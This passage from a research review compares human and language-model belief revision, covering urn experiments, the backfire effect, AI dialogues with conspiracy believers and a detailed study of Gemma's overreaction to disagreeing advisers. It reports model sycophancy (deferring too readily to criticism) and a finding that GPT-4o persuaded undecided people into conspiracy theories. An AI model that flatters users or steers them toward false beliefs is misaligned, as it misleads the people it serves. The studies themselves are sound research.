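People treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. Because those cards carried very little information, the resulting error was small. According to the formula, people's estimates are never more than about 1.5 percentage points too high, whereas under-reaction to strong evidence reaches 7 points in the table.

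Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people are unsure how strong a piece of evidence is, so they treat weak evidence as stronger than it is and strong evidence as weaker than it is. People who did better on a short test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers made smaller errors of both kinds. Errors also shrank over the 12 rounds.

The same pattern appears where people have much more at stake. Augenblick and colleagues studied data from a sports betting market and from options on the S&P 500 share index. They could not see how strong each piece of news was, so they used a property of Bayes' rule. A person who follows the rule changes her mind only when she learns something, so on average the squared changes in her probability must equal the fall in her uncertainty. They found that market probabilities moved too much long before an outcome, when most news is weak, and too little shortly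 before it. Market prices combine many traders' views and attitudes to risk, so this is indirect evidence about any one person.

If these results carry over to disagreement, people will probably overreact slightly to a bare "are you sure?" from someone who asks it almost as often after right answers as after wrong ones, and underreact to a contradiction from someone who is nearly always right.

### Draws that contradict the favourite

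The experiments described so far mostly measure how far people shift their beliefs when they start out thinking both answers are equally likely. A challenge comes when a person already favours one answer. In the urn example, someone who is rightly 97% sure that the urn is the mostly red one should drop to 93% if the next chip is blue.

Pitz, Downing and Reinhold (1967) found that people used more of the evidence when it supported the urn they already favoured. After a single contrary chip, many participants didn't revise their estimates at all, and some became more confident. Pitz later found that this bias almost disappeared when participants could not see their previous estimate. A visible record may have made them less willing to back down, as with the students who wrote their judgements on paper in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment.

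The evidence for this bias is mixed, though. Economists later tested for it in three experiments and found it in one. A single contrary result can also move people too far if they start out almost certain, because they tend to give too little weight to the reasons for that certainty.

### Details that say nothing

People also revise their beliefs when they have learned nothing relevant. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) asked participants to work out which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Some clues pointed to a suspect, while others described the investigation but were equally likely whoever was guilty. A second group read the same story but, instead of the irrelevant clues, got messages that there was no new information. A third group solved the same problem with urns, where white balls were the irrelevant evidence.

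| | Revised after irrelevant evidence | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Story with irrelevant clues | 76.3% | 14.2 |
| Urns with white balls | 63.6% | 10.3 |
| Story with "no information" messages | 61.7% | 5.1 |

In the story with irrelevant clues, many people went back to exactly 50%, even if they had strongly favoured one suspect. Albertazzi and colleagues classed 37% of that group as following this pattern, compared with 22% of the urn group and 9% of the group that received "no information" messages. People who reset to 50% are doing the opposite of being stubborn, because they discard all the evidence they have gathered.

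The group that received "no information" messages is a useful baseline. Its members changed their stated probability more than three fifths of the time just because they were asked again, though usually not by much.

### Learning how accurate an AI system is

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether people revise their opinion of an AI system as Bayes' rule prescribes. They had 240 Americans work with a simulated assistant on three tasks of ten questions each. They scripted the assistant to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel-planning questions and 90% of the questions about pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after each question and then estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

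To calculate how much each person should change their estimate, the researchers asked at the start of each task what it would be after one right answer and after one wrong one. Suppose someone gives the assistant a 70% chance of answering correctly, and says she would move to 73% after a right answer or 63% after a wrong one. Her estimate is equivalent to one based on nine earlier answers, because a tenth answer would change it by exactly those amounts. If the assistant then gets its first question wrong, she should drop to 63%.

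On average, people moved 52% as far as this benchmark prescribed, so in this example she would drop only to about 66%. Other ways of handling missing or inconsistent replies gave figures from 47 to 49%.

The shortfall may overstate how much people under-react to facts, because the benchmark depends on people's own predictions of how they would react. People may overestimate those reactions. Their predictions are also imprecise, and random error in a benchmark makes people look less responsive to it than they are. The main figure uses 3,430 updates because many predictions failed the strictest quality checks.

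The result also partly conflicts with the card experiment. One right or wrong answer is weak evidence of whether an assistant is right 60 or 70% of the time, so if people always over-reacted to weak evidence, participants would have changed their estimates too much. Participants here had to consider many possible levels of accuracy and knew none of the probabilities in advance. How people revise their beliefs therefore seems to depend on the form of the problem as well as the strength of the evidence.

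Opinions also carried over between tasks. Someone whose opinion of the assistant was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an opinion about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues count this as a departure from Bayes' rule because the tasks were unrelated. But participants believed they were using the same assistant throughout, and they could reasonably expect a system that is good at one task to be somewhat better than average at another.

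### News about oneself

Most people care more about how intelligent they are than about which urn a chip came from. Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2014) gave people an IQ test and then sent them four messages saying whether they had scored in the top half. Each message had a 75% chance of being true. Someone who thinks she has a 50% chance of being in the top half should move to 75% after one good message and to 25% after one bad one. The estimates imply that she would move only to about 57% after good news and 45% after bad news. When participants judged a robot's score, they under-reacted less and treated good and bad news alike.

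Similar experiments have had mixed results, so this finding may not show that people protect a flattering opinion of themselves. In a review of 11 such papers, three found a stronger response to good news, three found a stronger response to bad news, and five found no difference. But when psychologists ask people about their risk of illness or theft and then show them the average risk, they nearly always find that people respond more strongly to good news. Nobody has convincingly explained why the two groups of experiments conflict.

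### Two studies of the death penalty

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) is the classic study of strongly held beliefs. The researchers recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. The researchers swapped the two studies' methods for half of the students, so that neither conclusion was always paired with the better method.

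Students who supported or opposed the death penalty rated the study that agreed with them as more convincing and better conducted. After reading a brief summary of one result, they tended to move slightly towards it, but returned to their original view once they had read the details. At the end, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become less favourable.

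The uneven ratings may be rational. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder. She thinks a study has a 50% chance of being sound, and that sound studies are right 90% of the time and unsound ones 50% of the time. If the study finds no deterrence, then by Bayes' rule she should lower the chance she gives it of being sound from 50% to 34%, and her confidence in deterrence from 80% to 63%. If she then reads an equally good study that finds deterrence, her confidence should return to 80%. She may rate the study that agrees with her more highly, but on these assumptions she has no reason to end up more certain than she began.

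The growing division is therefore the more troubling result, and it is also the weaker one. Lord and colleagues asked students how much their views had changed and did not compare ratings from before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that students reported becoming more extreme even though direct comparisons of their attitudes showed little sign of it. When Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the death penalty experiment with a larger sample and randomly assigned the evidence, they found no general tendency for people to move away from studies they disagreed with. They reached the same conclusion in experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*

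### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

People can also keep a belief after learning that its original basis was false. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) had students try to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. They gave each student a score of 24, 17 or 10 out of 25, then admitted that they had fixed the scores in advance. Students given a high score still rated their ability higher than those given a low one.

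People can keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was false, which psychologists call belief perseverance. One explanation is that they have thought of other reasons to believe it. A student who hears she did well on a test might explain her score by deciding that she is sensitive to other people's feelings, and she still has that reason after learning that the score was invented. When researchers told participants about belief perseverance as well as the invented scores, most of the effect disappeared.

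The students had a personal interest in their ability, but people sometimes respond too little to retractions even when they have no such interest. Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2022), whose work Augenblick and colleagues summarise, found that people under-react to strong evidence and under-react even more to its retraction. However, another experiment found that people over-react to the retraction of some kinds of weaker information.

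Unlike most challenges in this report, debriefing discredits a reason for a belief without showing that the belief is false. A student who learns that her score was invented may still be good at recognising suicide notes. She should return to what she thought of her ability before the test, rather than conclude that she is bad at it.

### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

The strongest claim about stubbornness is that correcting people makes them more certain of their error. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) reported this backfire effect in *When Corrections Fail*. In 2005 they had 130 students read a mock news article in which President Bush appeared to suggest that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Some versions added a correction from an official report that had found no stockpiles. About a third of the conservatives who read no correction agreed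 that Iraq had such weapons, compared with nearly two thirds of those who read one.

A sample of 130 students contains only a few dozen conservatives, so this estimate was very uncertain. In a second experiment in 2006, the correction about weapons did not backfire among conservatives overall, but a correction about tax did. Among conservatives who saw the tax correction, 67% agreed that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue, compared with 36% of those who did not see it. A correction about stem cell research, which challenged a claim that liberals would want to believe, left liberals' beliefs roughly unchanged.

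Wood and Porter (2019) looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they tested corrections on 52 issues, many chosen because they divided Democrats from Republicans. None of the corrections backfired. People's beliefs generally became more accurate, even when the facts were unfavourable to their own side.

In a later study with Porter and Wood, Nyhan and Reifler found that corrections to Donald Trump's claims made his supporters' factual beliefs more accurate but hardly changed their opinion of him. This may be why political beliefs seem so resistant to evidence. Someone who accepts that a politician got a crime figure wrong can still vote for him, and an observer who sees only the vote may conclude that the correction failed.

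*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2023) brings together many survey experiments on political persuasion. Evidence and arguments usually moved people's opinions in the intended direction, often by only a few percentage points. Supporters and opponents moved by similar amounts, so the gap between them stayed about the same. Part of the change faded over the following weeks, but some lasted.

People who move away from the evidence they receive may have misunderstood it rather than resisted it. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, showed 304 Americans AI-generated replies about factual claims and matters of opinion. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100% before and after each reply. A surprisingly large number of responses moved away from the AI's position, often because the participant had misunderstood which side the AI was taking. A researcher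 who didn't check for misunderstanding could mistake such responses for backfire.

### Conversations with conspiracy believers

Most correction experiments show everyone the same few sentences. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested a longer and more specific challenge in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory, such as a plot behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence over three rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model.

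Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, or roughly 17 points on a 100-point scale. About a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint, so they no longer thought the theory more likely true than false. The reduction had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged more than 99% of them true.

The drop from about 84 to 67 is far larger than the few points typical of a short political message, though most participants still believed the theory. Bayes' rule gives the same drop when an adviser who is right 72% of the time disagrees. Whether the drop was too small depends on how reliable participants should have thought the model was, and nobody told them how reliable it was.

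Later experiments suggest that the reduction in belief came mostly from the content of the argument. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found a similar reduction when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect doesn't depend on a special trust in machines. In another follow-up, Costello and colleagues told the model to persuade without using facts, and it had little effect. However, most of these experiments come from overlapping teams and rely on people's own ratings of their beliefs.

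In 2026, however, Costello and another group of colleagues reported that GPT-4o could persuade undecided people to believe conspiracy theories about as effectively as it could argue them out of such beliefs. People who respond to detailed arguments will sometimes respond to false ones, so a large change of mind is not always an improvement.

How confident the challenger sounds may also matter. Wu and colleagues found that detailed, moderately confident replies were associated with the largest changes in belief. Highly confident replies also changed how strongly people held their beliefs, but led fewer of them to switch sides.

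### Which claims about stubbornness hold up

People update too little on strong evidence, but the size of the shortfall varies. They used most of the evidence from a single draw from an urn but much less of the evidence from a long series of draws, so the figure of one half from the experiment with an AI assistant is not a general rate of human updating. A researcher who compares people with a language model needs to give both the same amount of evidence, with the same reliability and in the same form.

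There is also good support for the findings that people tend to keep a belief after the evidence for it is retracted and that they scrutinize unwelcome studies more harshly, though harsher scrutiny can be reasonable. Comparisons with models should no longer use the backfire effect to represent how people respond, or the claim that people usually become more extreme after reading mixed evidence. When people read a short argument against a political belief, they usually move a few points towards the argument and stay on the same side. A model that becomes more confident when it meets counter-arguments, as Prasad and Nguyen's debaters did, is not reproducing a normal human response to contrary evidence.

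## Whether models revise too little or too much by Bayes' rule

Psychologists can calculate how much each draw from an urn should change a person's belief, which is how they know that people under-react to a long series of draws. Most sycophancy experiments don't tell the model how reliable the challenger is, so we can't tell how many of the model's changes of answer were justified. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025; later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues gave models an adviser with a stated accuracy and compared the models' responses with Bayes' rule. They found that the same model can err in both directions. It becomes overconfident in an answer when shown that it gave that answer, but it also gives too much weight to disagreement.

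### A question in two turns

Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Kumaran and colleagues asked it 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two answer letters. To bring its confidence closer to its accuracy, they had first rescaled these probabilities using 40,000 similar questions. The model got 75.6% of those questions right.

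A second prompt then repeated the question, added advice from another language model and asked for a final answer. The adviser's answer was the same as Gemma's first answer, the other answer, or replaced by "xx". The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100%. Gemma's first answer was either visible or also replaced by "xx". The researchers tested every question in all 36 combinations. They invented the adviser, so they could pair any answer with any accuracy.

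A model's only record of a conversation is the text it receives. Hiding the first answer therefore removed Gemma's record of which option it had chosen but left its knowledge of geography unchanged. This let the researchers separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of having already answered.

### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed 13.1% of its answers when they were visible to it and 32.5% when they were hidden. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never changed a visible answer, but the averages imply that it changed roughly 12% of hidden ones. Those changes reflect chance and small differences in wording, so they are a baseline like the one Hao and colleagues obtained by asking models to reconsider alone.

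Kumaran and colleagues then compared Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence that Bayes' rule prescribes. The table gives the average difference in percentage points. A positive number means that Gemma's confidence was too high.

| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

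An adviser who gives no answer provides no evidence, so Gemma's confidence should not have changed. It stayed the same when its first answer was hidden, but ended 21 points too high when that answer was visible, an effect Kumaran and colleagues call choice-supportive bias. When the adviser disagreed with a hidden answer, Gemma's confidence ended 30 points too low.

When the adviser disagreed with a visible answer, the two errors partly cancelled out and left Gemma too confident by 9 points. This condition is closest to an ordinary chat, where the model's earlier answer stays visible. Gemma therefore revised slightly too little overall, even though it gave too much weight to the disagreement itself.

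The researchers measured that overreaction by dividing each change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's changes were 2.58 times the prescribed size after opposing advice and 1.10 times after supporting advice. With the answer visible, the ratio for opposing advice was 2.0, after the researchers subtracted the average boost in confidence that Gemma got from seeing its answer.

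In the earlier example, someone who is 80% sure should fall to 63% when an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. A drop 2.58 times as large would take her to 37%, so she would abandon an answer she should have kept. If the adviser agreed, she should rise to 90%, and a rise 1.10 times as large would take her to 91%.

### What the ratios can show

Under Bayes' rule, someone who starts out confident should lose more confidence after disagreement than they gain after agreement. Someone who is 80% sure, and who meets each of the six levels of accuracy equally often, should lose 31 points on average after disagreement and gain 11 after agreement, a drop about three times as large as the gain. Kumaran and colleagues also treat larger drops than gains as evidence of overreaction. After they adjusted for whether the answer was visible, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence by 41 to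 58 points, while supporting advice raised it by 17 points when the answer was hidden. This difference alone doesn't show that Gemma overreacted, which can be determined only by comparing its changes in confidence with those Bayes' rule prescribes.

The 2.58 ratio is an average and cannot apply to every case. When an adviser who is right 90% of the time disagrees, someone who is 80% sure should drop by 49 points, and 2.58 times that is more than 100. The ratio also becomes very large when the prescribed change is tiny. A model that is 95% sure should drop only about 2 points when an adviser who is right 60% of the time disagrees, so a drop of 20 points gives a ratio of nearly nine. If the adviser is right half the time, the prescribed change is zero and the ratio is undefined. Kumaran and colleagues do not explain how they handled those cases. The average shortfall of 30 points avoids these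 problems and also shows a large overreaction.

The figure of 1.10 for supporting advice is harder to interpret, because confidence cannot rise above 100%. Someone who is 80% sure should gain 17 points when an adviser who is right 90% of the time agrees, and she cannot gain more than 20, so the ratio of her actual gain to the prescribed gain cannot exceed about 1.2. This ceiling does not fully explain the difference between the two kinds of advice. Log-odds have no ceiling, and on that scale the changes in the earlier example, to 37% and 91%, are still 2.3 and 1.1 times the prescribed size.

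Gemma overreacted most clearly to an adviser with 50% accuracy, which the prompt described as random chance. Disagreement from such an adviser is worthless as evidence, so a Bayesian would keep any answer she was more than 50% sure of. When Gemma could not see its first answer, it switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 77%. With advisers who were right 60% and 70% of the time, that threshold rose to 92% and 96%, while a Bayesian's would be 60% and 70%.

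Kumaran and colleagues also point out that Gemma's switching fell off sharply above these levels of confidence. This is not an error in itself, because the switching of a Bayesian who always picks the more likely option falls off just as sharply, though at a lower level of confidence. Gemma also followed accurate advisers more often than inaccurate ones, as it should.

Training on human ratings may have made models too deferential, as research on sycophancy suggests. Kumaran and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because they would expect a sycophantic model to overreact to agreement as well as disagreement. The ceiling on how much agreement can raise confidence weakens that argument. Their stronger reason is that sycophancy alone would not make a model keep an answer merely because its earlier answer was visible.

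### An adviser with the same training data

Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma in the prompt that the adviser had learned from the same data set. Two such models would probably share some mistakes, but the researchers' benchmark assumes that the models' errors are independent. The researchers do not discuss this problem, although its likely effect is easy to calculate.

An answerer is 80% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions, and an adviser is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 6 questions. If their shared training makes both wrong on 10 instead, the error covariance is 0.04. The adviser then disagrees on 20 questions that the answerer got right and 10 that it got wrong. After a disagreement, the answerer's confidence should be 20/30, or 67%, rather than the 63% that independent errors would give.

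Shared mistakes would therefore make the overreaction in this example worse, since a fall from 80% to 37% would be 3.3 times as large as Bayes' rule prescribes. They would also make agreement less informative, because the two models would more often agree on a wrong answer. Confidence after agreement should then be 86% rather than 90%, and a rise to 91% would be about twice as large as it should be. The finding that Gemma responds almost correctly to agreement therefore depends on assuming that the models' mistakes are independent.

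The effect of shared mistakes on disagreement reverses when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the answerer's confidence. If an adviser who is right 90% of the time disagrees with someone who is 80% sure, that person's confidence should fall to 31% if their errors are independent and to 22% with the same covariance. Some of Gemma's largest drops may therefore have been less excessive than the benchmark suggests. But shared mistakes cannot justify its response to the adviser who was no better than chance, because disagreement from such an adviser who makes some of the same mistakes should leave a confident answerer slightly more confident.

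### Why a visible answer is hard to give up

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma sticks to a visible answer simply by copying it without rereading the question. They asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly, and sometimes displayed the wrong number as its earlier answer. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its own correct ones. It must have reread the question, although it still kept about a quarter of the planted errors.

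Another possibility is that models trust what is written in the prompt more than what they have to recall. The researchers put 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt, so Gemma did not have to recall anything. It still changed its answer less often when it could see that answer (17.2%) than when it could not (33.2%).

The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

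This last test suggests that Gemma gave extra weight to its first answer because the answer was its own. Gemma does not always give the same answer twice, so seeing its first answer is a little like getting a second opinion and could justify some extra confidence. But another model's answer should be at least as useful, because that model is less likely to repeat Gemma's mistakes, and the answer attributed to another model made no difference.

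Tran found that token probabilities can rise merely because an answer already appears in the text. The test is relevant to this problem because the answer attributed to another model also appeared in the text, and repetition alone did not make Gemma keep it. However, Kumaran and colleagues report only how often Gemma changed its answer, not its confidence. Gemma's stated confidence might also have behaved differently, since Kumaran later found that stated confidence and token probabilities are not interchangeable.

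Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found that choice-supportive bias increased with a model's perceived control. The bias also varied greatly with the wording of the prompt and may be weaker in larger models.

### Other models in the same experiment

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the latitude experiment on a larger version of Gemma and on two OpenAI models, which got harder questions so that their accuracy would be close to that of Gemma 3 12B. The table shows how all four models responded to opposing advice. The last column gives the difference from Bayes' rule, in percentage points, when the first answer was visible.

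| Model | Changed, answer hidden | Changed, answer visible | Size of drop relative to Bayes' rule, answer hidden | Final confidence relative to Bayes' rule, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | −25 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available | not available |

All three models whose confidence the researchers could measure revised too much after disagreement when their own answer was hidden from them. When the answer was visible, as it would be in a chat, one model revised too little, one revised by about the right amount on average, and GPT-4o revised far too much. Without any advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its hidden answers and only 0.7% of its visible ones, but a single disagreement was enough to overcome this tendency to keep visible answers.

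The views that began with overconfident debaters and sycophantic assistants can therefore each describe part of the same behaviour. The stronger of a model's two biases determines which view fits it better. A model with a near-zero average, like Gemma 3 27B, may still have responded poorly to individual questions, because drops that are too large on some questions can offset drops that are too small on others.

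A fifth model, a small one from DeepSeek, could not use the advice. On an arithmetic task, it changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%).

The two biases also appear outside questions about latitude. Kumaran and colleagues built a statistical model that included both biases and fitted it to Gemma 3 12B's responses to factual questions with four options. The fitted model then predicted Gemma's confidence and changes of answer on school mathematics problems fairly closely.

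### How people change their minds about what they see

Kumaran and colleagues based their design on experiments in which people make a quick visual judgement and can then revise it. In a study by Resulaj and colleagues (2009), people moved a handle towards one of two targets to show which way a cloud of dots was drifting. The dots vanished as soon as the hand started to move, but people sometimes changed direction midway, and they corrected more errors this way than they introduced. They apparently kept processing what they had seen after they began to answer.

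In later experiments by Fleming and colleagues, people saw more dots after they had chosen. Rollwage and colleagues (2020) recorded brain activity in a similar task and found that highly confident people processed later evidence that supported their choice but largely failed to process evidence against it. Kappes and colleagues (2020) found a related bias in how people use others' opinions. People took account of how much money a partner had staked on a judgement when the partner agreed with them, but made little use of the amount when the partner disagreed.

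These people gave contrary evidence too little weight, whereas Gemma gave it too much. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma is stubborn because seeing its own answer raises its confidence before any evidence arrives, not because it then discounts evidence against that answer. They could not fully test whether Gemma favours supporting evidence, because its confidence in answers it could see was mostly above 90% when the adviser agreed, which left little room for it to rise.

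People show something like Gemma's response to its own answer. In an experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon (2007), which Kumaran and colleagues describe, people first chose between two possible directions for a field of moving dots and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates were heavily biased towards the side they had chosen. One explanation is that people act as if their first choice were certainly right, which makes later judgements simpler and more consistent but less accurate.

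The amount of evidence people need before they switch also depends on their role in producing it. In *Controllability boosts neural and cognitive signatures of changes-of-mind in uncertain environments*, 33 people viewed sequences of tilted bars drawn from one of two overlapping categories. In one condition, they reported the category, which sometimes changed without warning. In the other, they were told a category and had to press the key that drew bars from it, but the keys sometimes swapped without warning. The evidence was equally strong in both conditions, but people changed their response on 32% of trials as observers and 22% when in control.

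People in control needed more contrary evidence than observers to change their minds, and they were less confident when they did. But they were slightly more accurate, at 81.9% compared with 78.4%, so revising less does not always mean reasoning worse. Observers may have switched too readily, since each sequence was noisy and the source usually stayed the same. The right response in this task could also change over time, unlike the latitude of a city.

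None of these experiments can reproduce the condition in which Gemma's answer was hidden. A researcher can delete an answer from a model's prompt without changing the other information available to the model, but a person who has just answered a question remembers her answer. Asking how confident she is may make that answer more memorable. A researcher could wait until she forgets it, but by then she may also have forgotten some of her reasons or learned something new.

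Only the results in which models could see their earlier answer are therefore comparable with human results. Even that comparison is imperfect, because Gemma saw only the letter it had chosen, while a person may also remember why she chose it. Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. That explanation would not apply to a model that sees only its chosen letter.

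### Longer tasks and evidence of unknown strength

Gemma received a single piece of advice along with its accuracy. In most real tasks, a model has to judge the strength of the evidence for itself and revise its beliefs repeatedly. Several studies have compared models with a Bayesian standard under these conditions and found that models revise too little on some tasks and too much on others.

In Ilanyan and Jain's *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Llama-3.1-70B estimated what cards its opponent held in two-player poker, where both the opponent's bets and the visible cards are evidence. The model's revisions were three to six times as large as they should have been, and they barely correlated with the strength of the evidence (about 0.06). It gave weak hands a probability of 17% when the Bayesian calculation gave 66%.

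Ilanyan and Jain describe this as inertia because the estimates stayed slightly closer to a calculation that ignored the betting than to one that included it. That is compatible with oversized revisions, since a model can change its estimate a lot without getting any closer to the right one. A model that moves by about the same amount whatever it learns will revise too much on weak evidence and may revise too little on strong evidence.

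*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tracks three open models through longer games. In the simplest, the model repeatedly chose between two actions, A and B, against an opponent of one of two types. If one type plays A 70% of the time and the other 30%, each A the opponent plays is as informative as a red chip from one of Edwards's urns. An A in the tenth round is as informative as one in the first, so each should change a Bayesian's log-odds by the same amount.

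Sobotka and colleagues used probes to estimate the models' beliefs from their internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B revised these beliefs by about the amount Bayes' rule prescribes in the early rounds, but later revised them too little. By the tenth round, the correlation between the models' revisions and the prescribed ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. In poker and in a game about identifying a player who does not know a secret word, it fell that far by the third turn. In the early rounds, the models' stated beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely than their internal ones.

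The decline resembles people's failure to use all the evidence in a long series of draws. But the models may not have acted on the beliefs the probes detected, because Sobotka and colleagues trained the probes to extract the most accurate estimate they could. In about 95% of the simple games, a player who acted on that estimate would have expected a higher score than the model's choices gave it.

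Models overreacted when they planned laboratory experiments. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search for the best protein, catalyst or set of reaction conditions. The models proposed a batch of experiments, received the results and proposed another, usually for ten rounds. A separate language model estimated from their reasoning what probability they assigned to each ingredient being in the best solution.

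No one knew how strong the evidence was in these tasks, so Akke and colleagues tested whether the models' beliefs were consistent over time. A rational agent cannot predict the direction of its own next revision. If its high probability estimates tend to fall and its low ones to rise, it must have overreacted to what it learned earlier. The models showed this pattern in every round, and their first revision was about three times as large as the later ones.

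Measurement error can create the same pattern. Suppose a model's belief stays at 60%, but a researcher measures it as 70% and then as 50%. The belief seems to have risen too far and fallen back, although it never moved. Akke and colleagues corrected for this error and still found overreaction. It appeared whether the prompt used the real chemical names, replaced them with generic labels or disguised the task as a choice among cars, animals and trees, so prior knowledge of chemistry did not prevent it.

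They contrast this result with a finding by He and colleagues (2025) that models tended to drift back to their initial opinions when they reasoned repeatedly about forecasts or academic papers without new data. A model may thus keep an opinion while it is only reasoning, but abandon it too quickly once results arrive.

The order of the evidence can also affect models' verdicts. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had models play the court in historical criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. The models received the evidence in three rounds, with either the most or the least incriminating items first. When the items were roughly independent, the larger models' estimates of guilt correlated moderately with those calculated by Bayes' rule. But models convicted more often when the most incriminating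 evidence came first, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule.

Only the verdicts after the last round can show a true effect of order, because before then the two groups have seen different evidence. Cheng and colleagues compare the effect to motivated reasoning in people, who may discount later evidence that contradicts an early commitment. But they report that conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, which suggests the models did respond to the later evidence, perhaps too much.

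Whether a model revises too much or too little also depends partly on its instructions. When the prompt asked for Bayesian updating, GPT-5 convicted after the first round in 87.0% of cases if it had seen the most incriminating evidence and in 21.9% if it had seen the least. When the prompt described a rule that pulls every conclusion back towards a reference belief, the rates were 26.1% and 2.5%.

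A model can make both errors in the same revision. *AGM-Bench* tests whether models follow logical rules for changing their beliefs, such as accepting new information and leaving unrelated beliefs alone. It does not use probabilities, so it cannot show whether a revision was the right size. The seven models tested usually accepted the new information but also gave up beliefs it did not affect. Over a series of revisions, they kept using information that had been retracted. Models trained to reason, such as o3-mini, did better on a single revision but got worse faster over several, so a test with one challenge may overstate how well they cope with a long disagreement.

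## What happens when people and models face the same challenge

Most studies of people and most studies of models use different questions, challenges and measures, so a difference in their results may come from the methods. A few experiments have given people and models the same task. In some of these, the model answers as itself, so researchers can compare its revisions directly with a person's. In most, researchers tell the model to imitate a person, often to test whether models could replace participants in social research.

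When a model imitates a person, it shows what it predicts the person would do, which may differ from how it revises its own answers. Suppose a model would give up its answer about absinthe at the first objection, but correctly predicts that a stubborn participant would keep hers. Its imitation is accurate even though it would have behaved differently itself. A poor imitation is at most indirect evidence of how the model revises, because the model's own habits may have influenced its prediction.

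A model can also start imitating people without being told to. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave models versions of famous psychology experiments, including Asch's line test. Naming the experiment in the prompt made gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, conform to the majority's wrong answer, although it had no assigned character. It sometimes wrote the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead. Naming the experiment made no difference to two Llama models. Some models may therefore reproduce a well-known human result because they recognise the experiment.

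*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) compares models' conformity with the 32% that Asch reported for people in 1951, but the tasks were different. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading seven identical wrong answers, and no people answered those questions. Asch's participants judged lines in front of other people.

### Updating on a clue

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) replicated a study that Cao and colleagues had run with people in 2019. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for their own view on the same problem and compared the answers with existing human data. In the problem, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The respondent estimates the chance that the man is the doctor, learns which of the two recently performed surgery, and estimates the chance again. The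 respondent also estimates what share of doctors and nurses of that person's sex perform surgery.

These estimates are enough to apply Bayes' rule. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that the man is the doctor, then learns that the woman performed surgery. If they believe that 30% of female doctors and 1% of female nurses perform surgery, they should now be 93% sure that the woman is the doctor. The clue is evidence against their first opinion, so it is a challenge in the sense used here, even though nobody has disagreed with them.

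Vitali and Banaji compared 294 people with 420 responses from each model. People and models both ended close to the probabilities that their own estimates implied. However, in at least 99% of responses, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, which makes the Bayesian answer 100%. A model cannot overreact to evidence this decisive, so we can learn little from the result about how people and models compare when the evidence is doubtful, as another person's opinion usually is.

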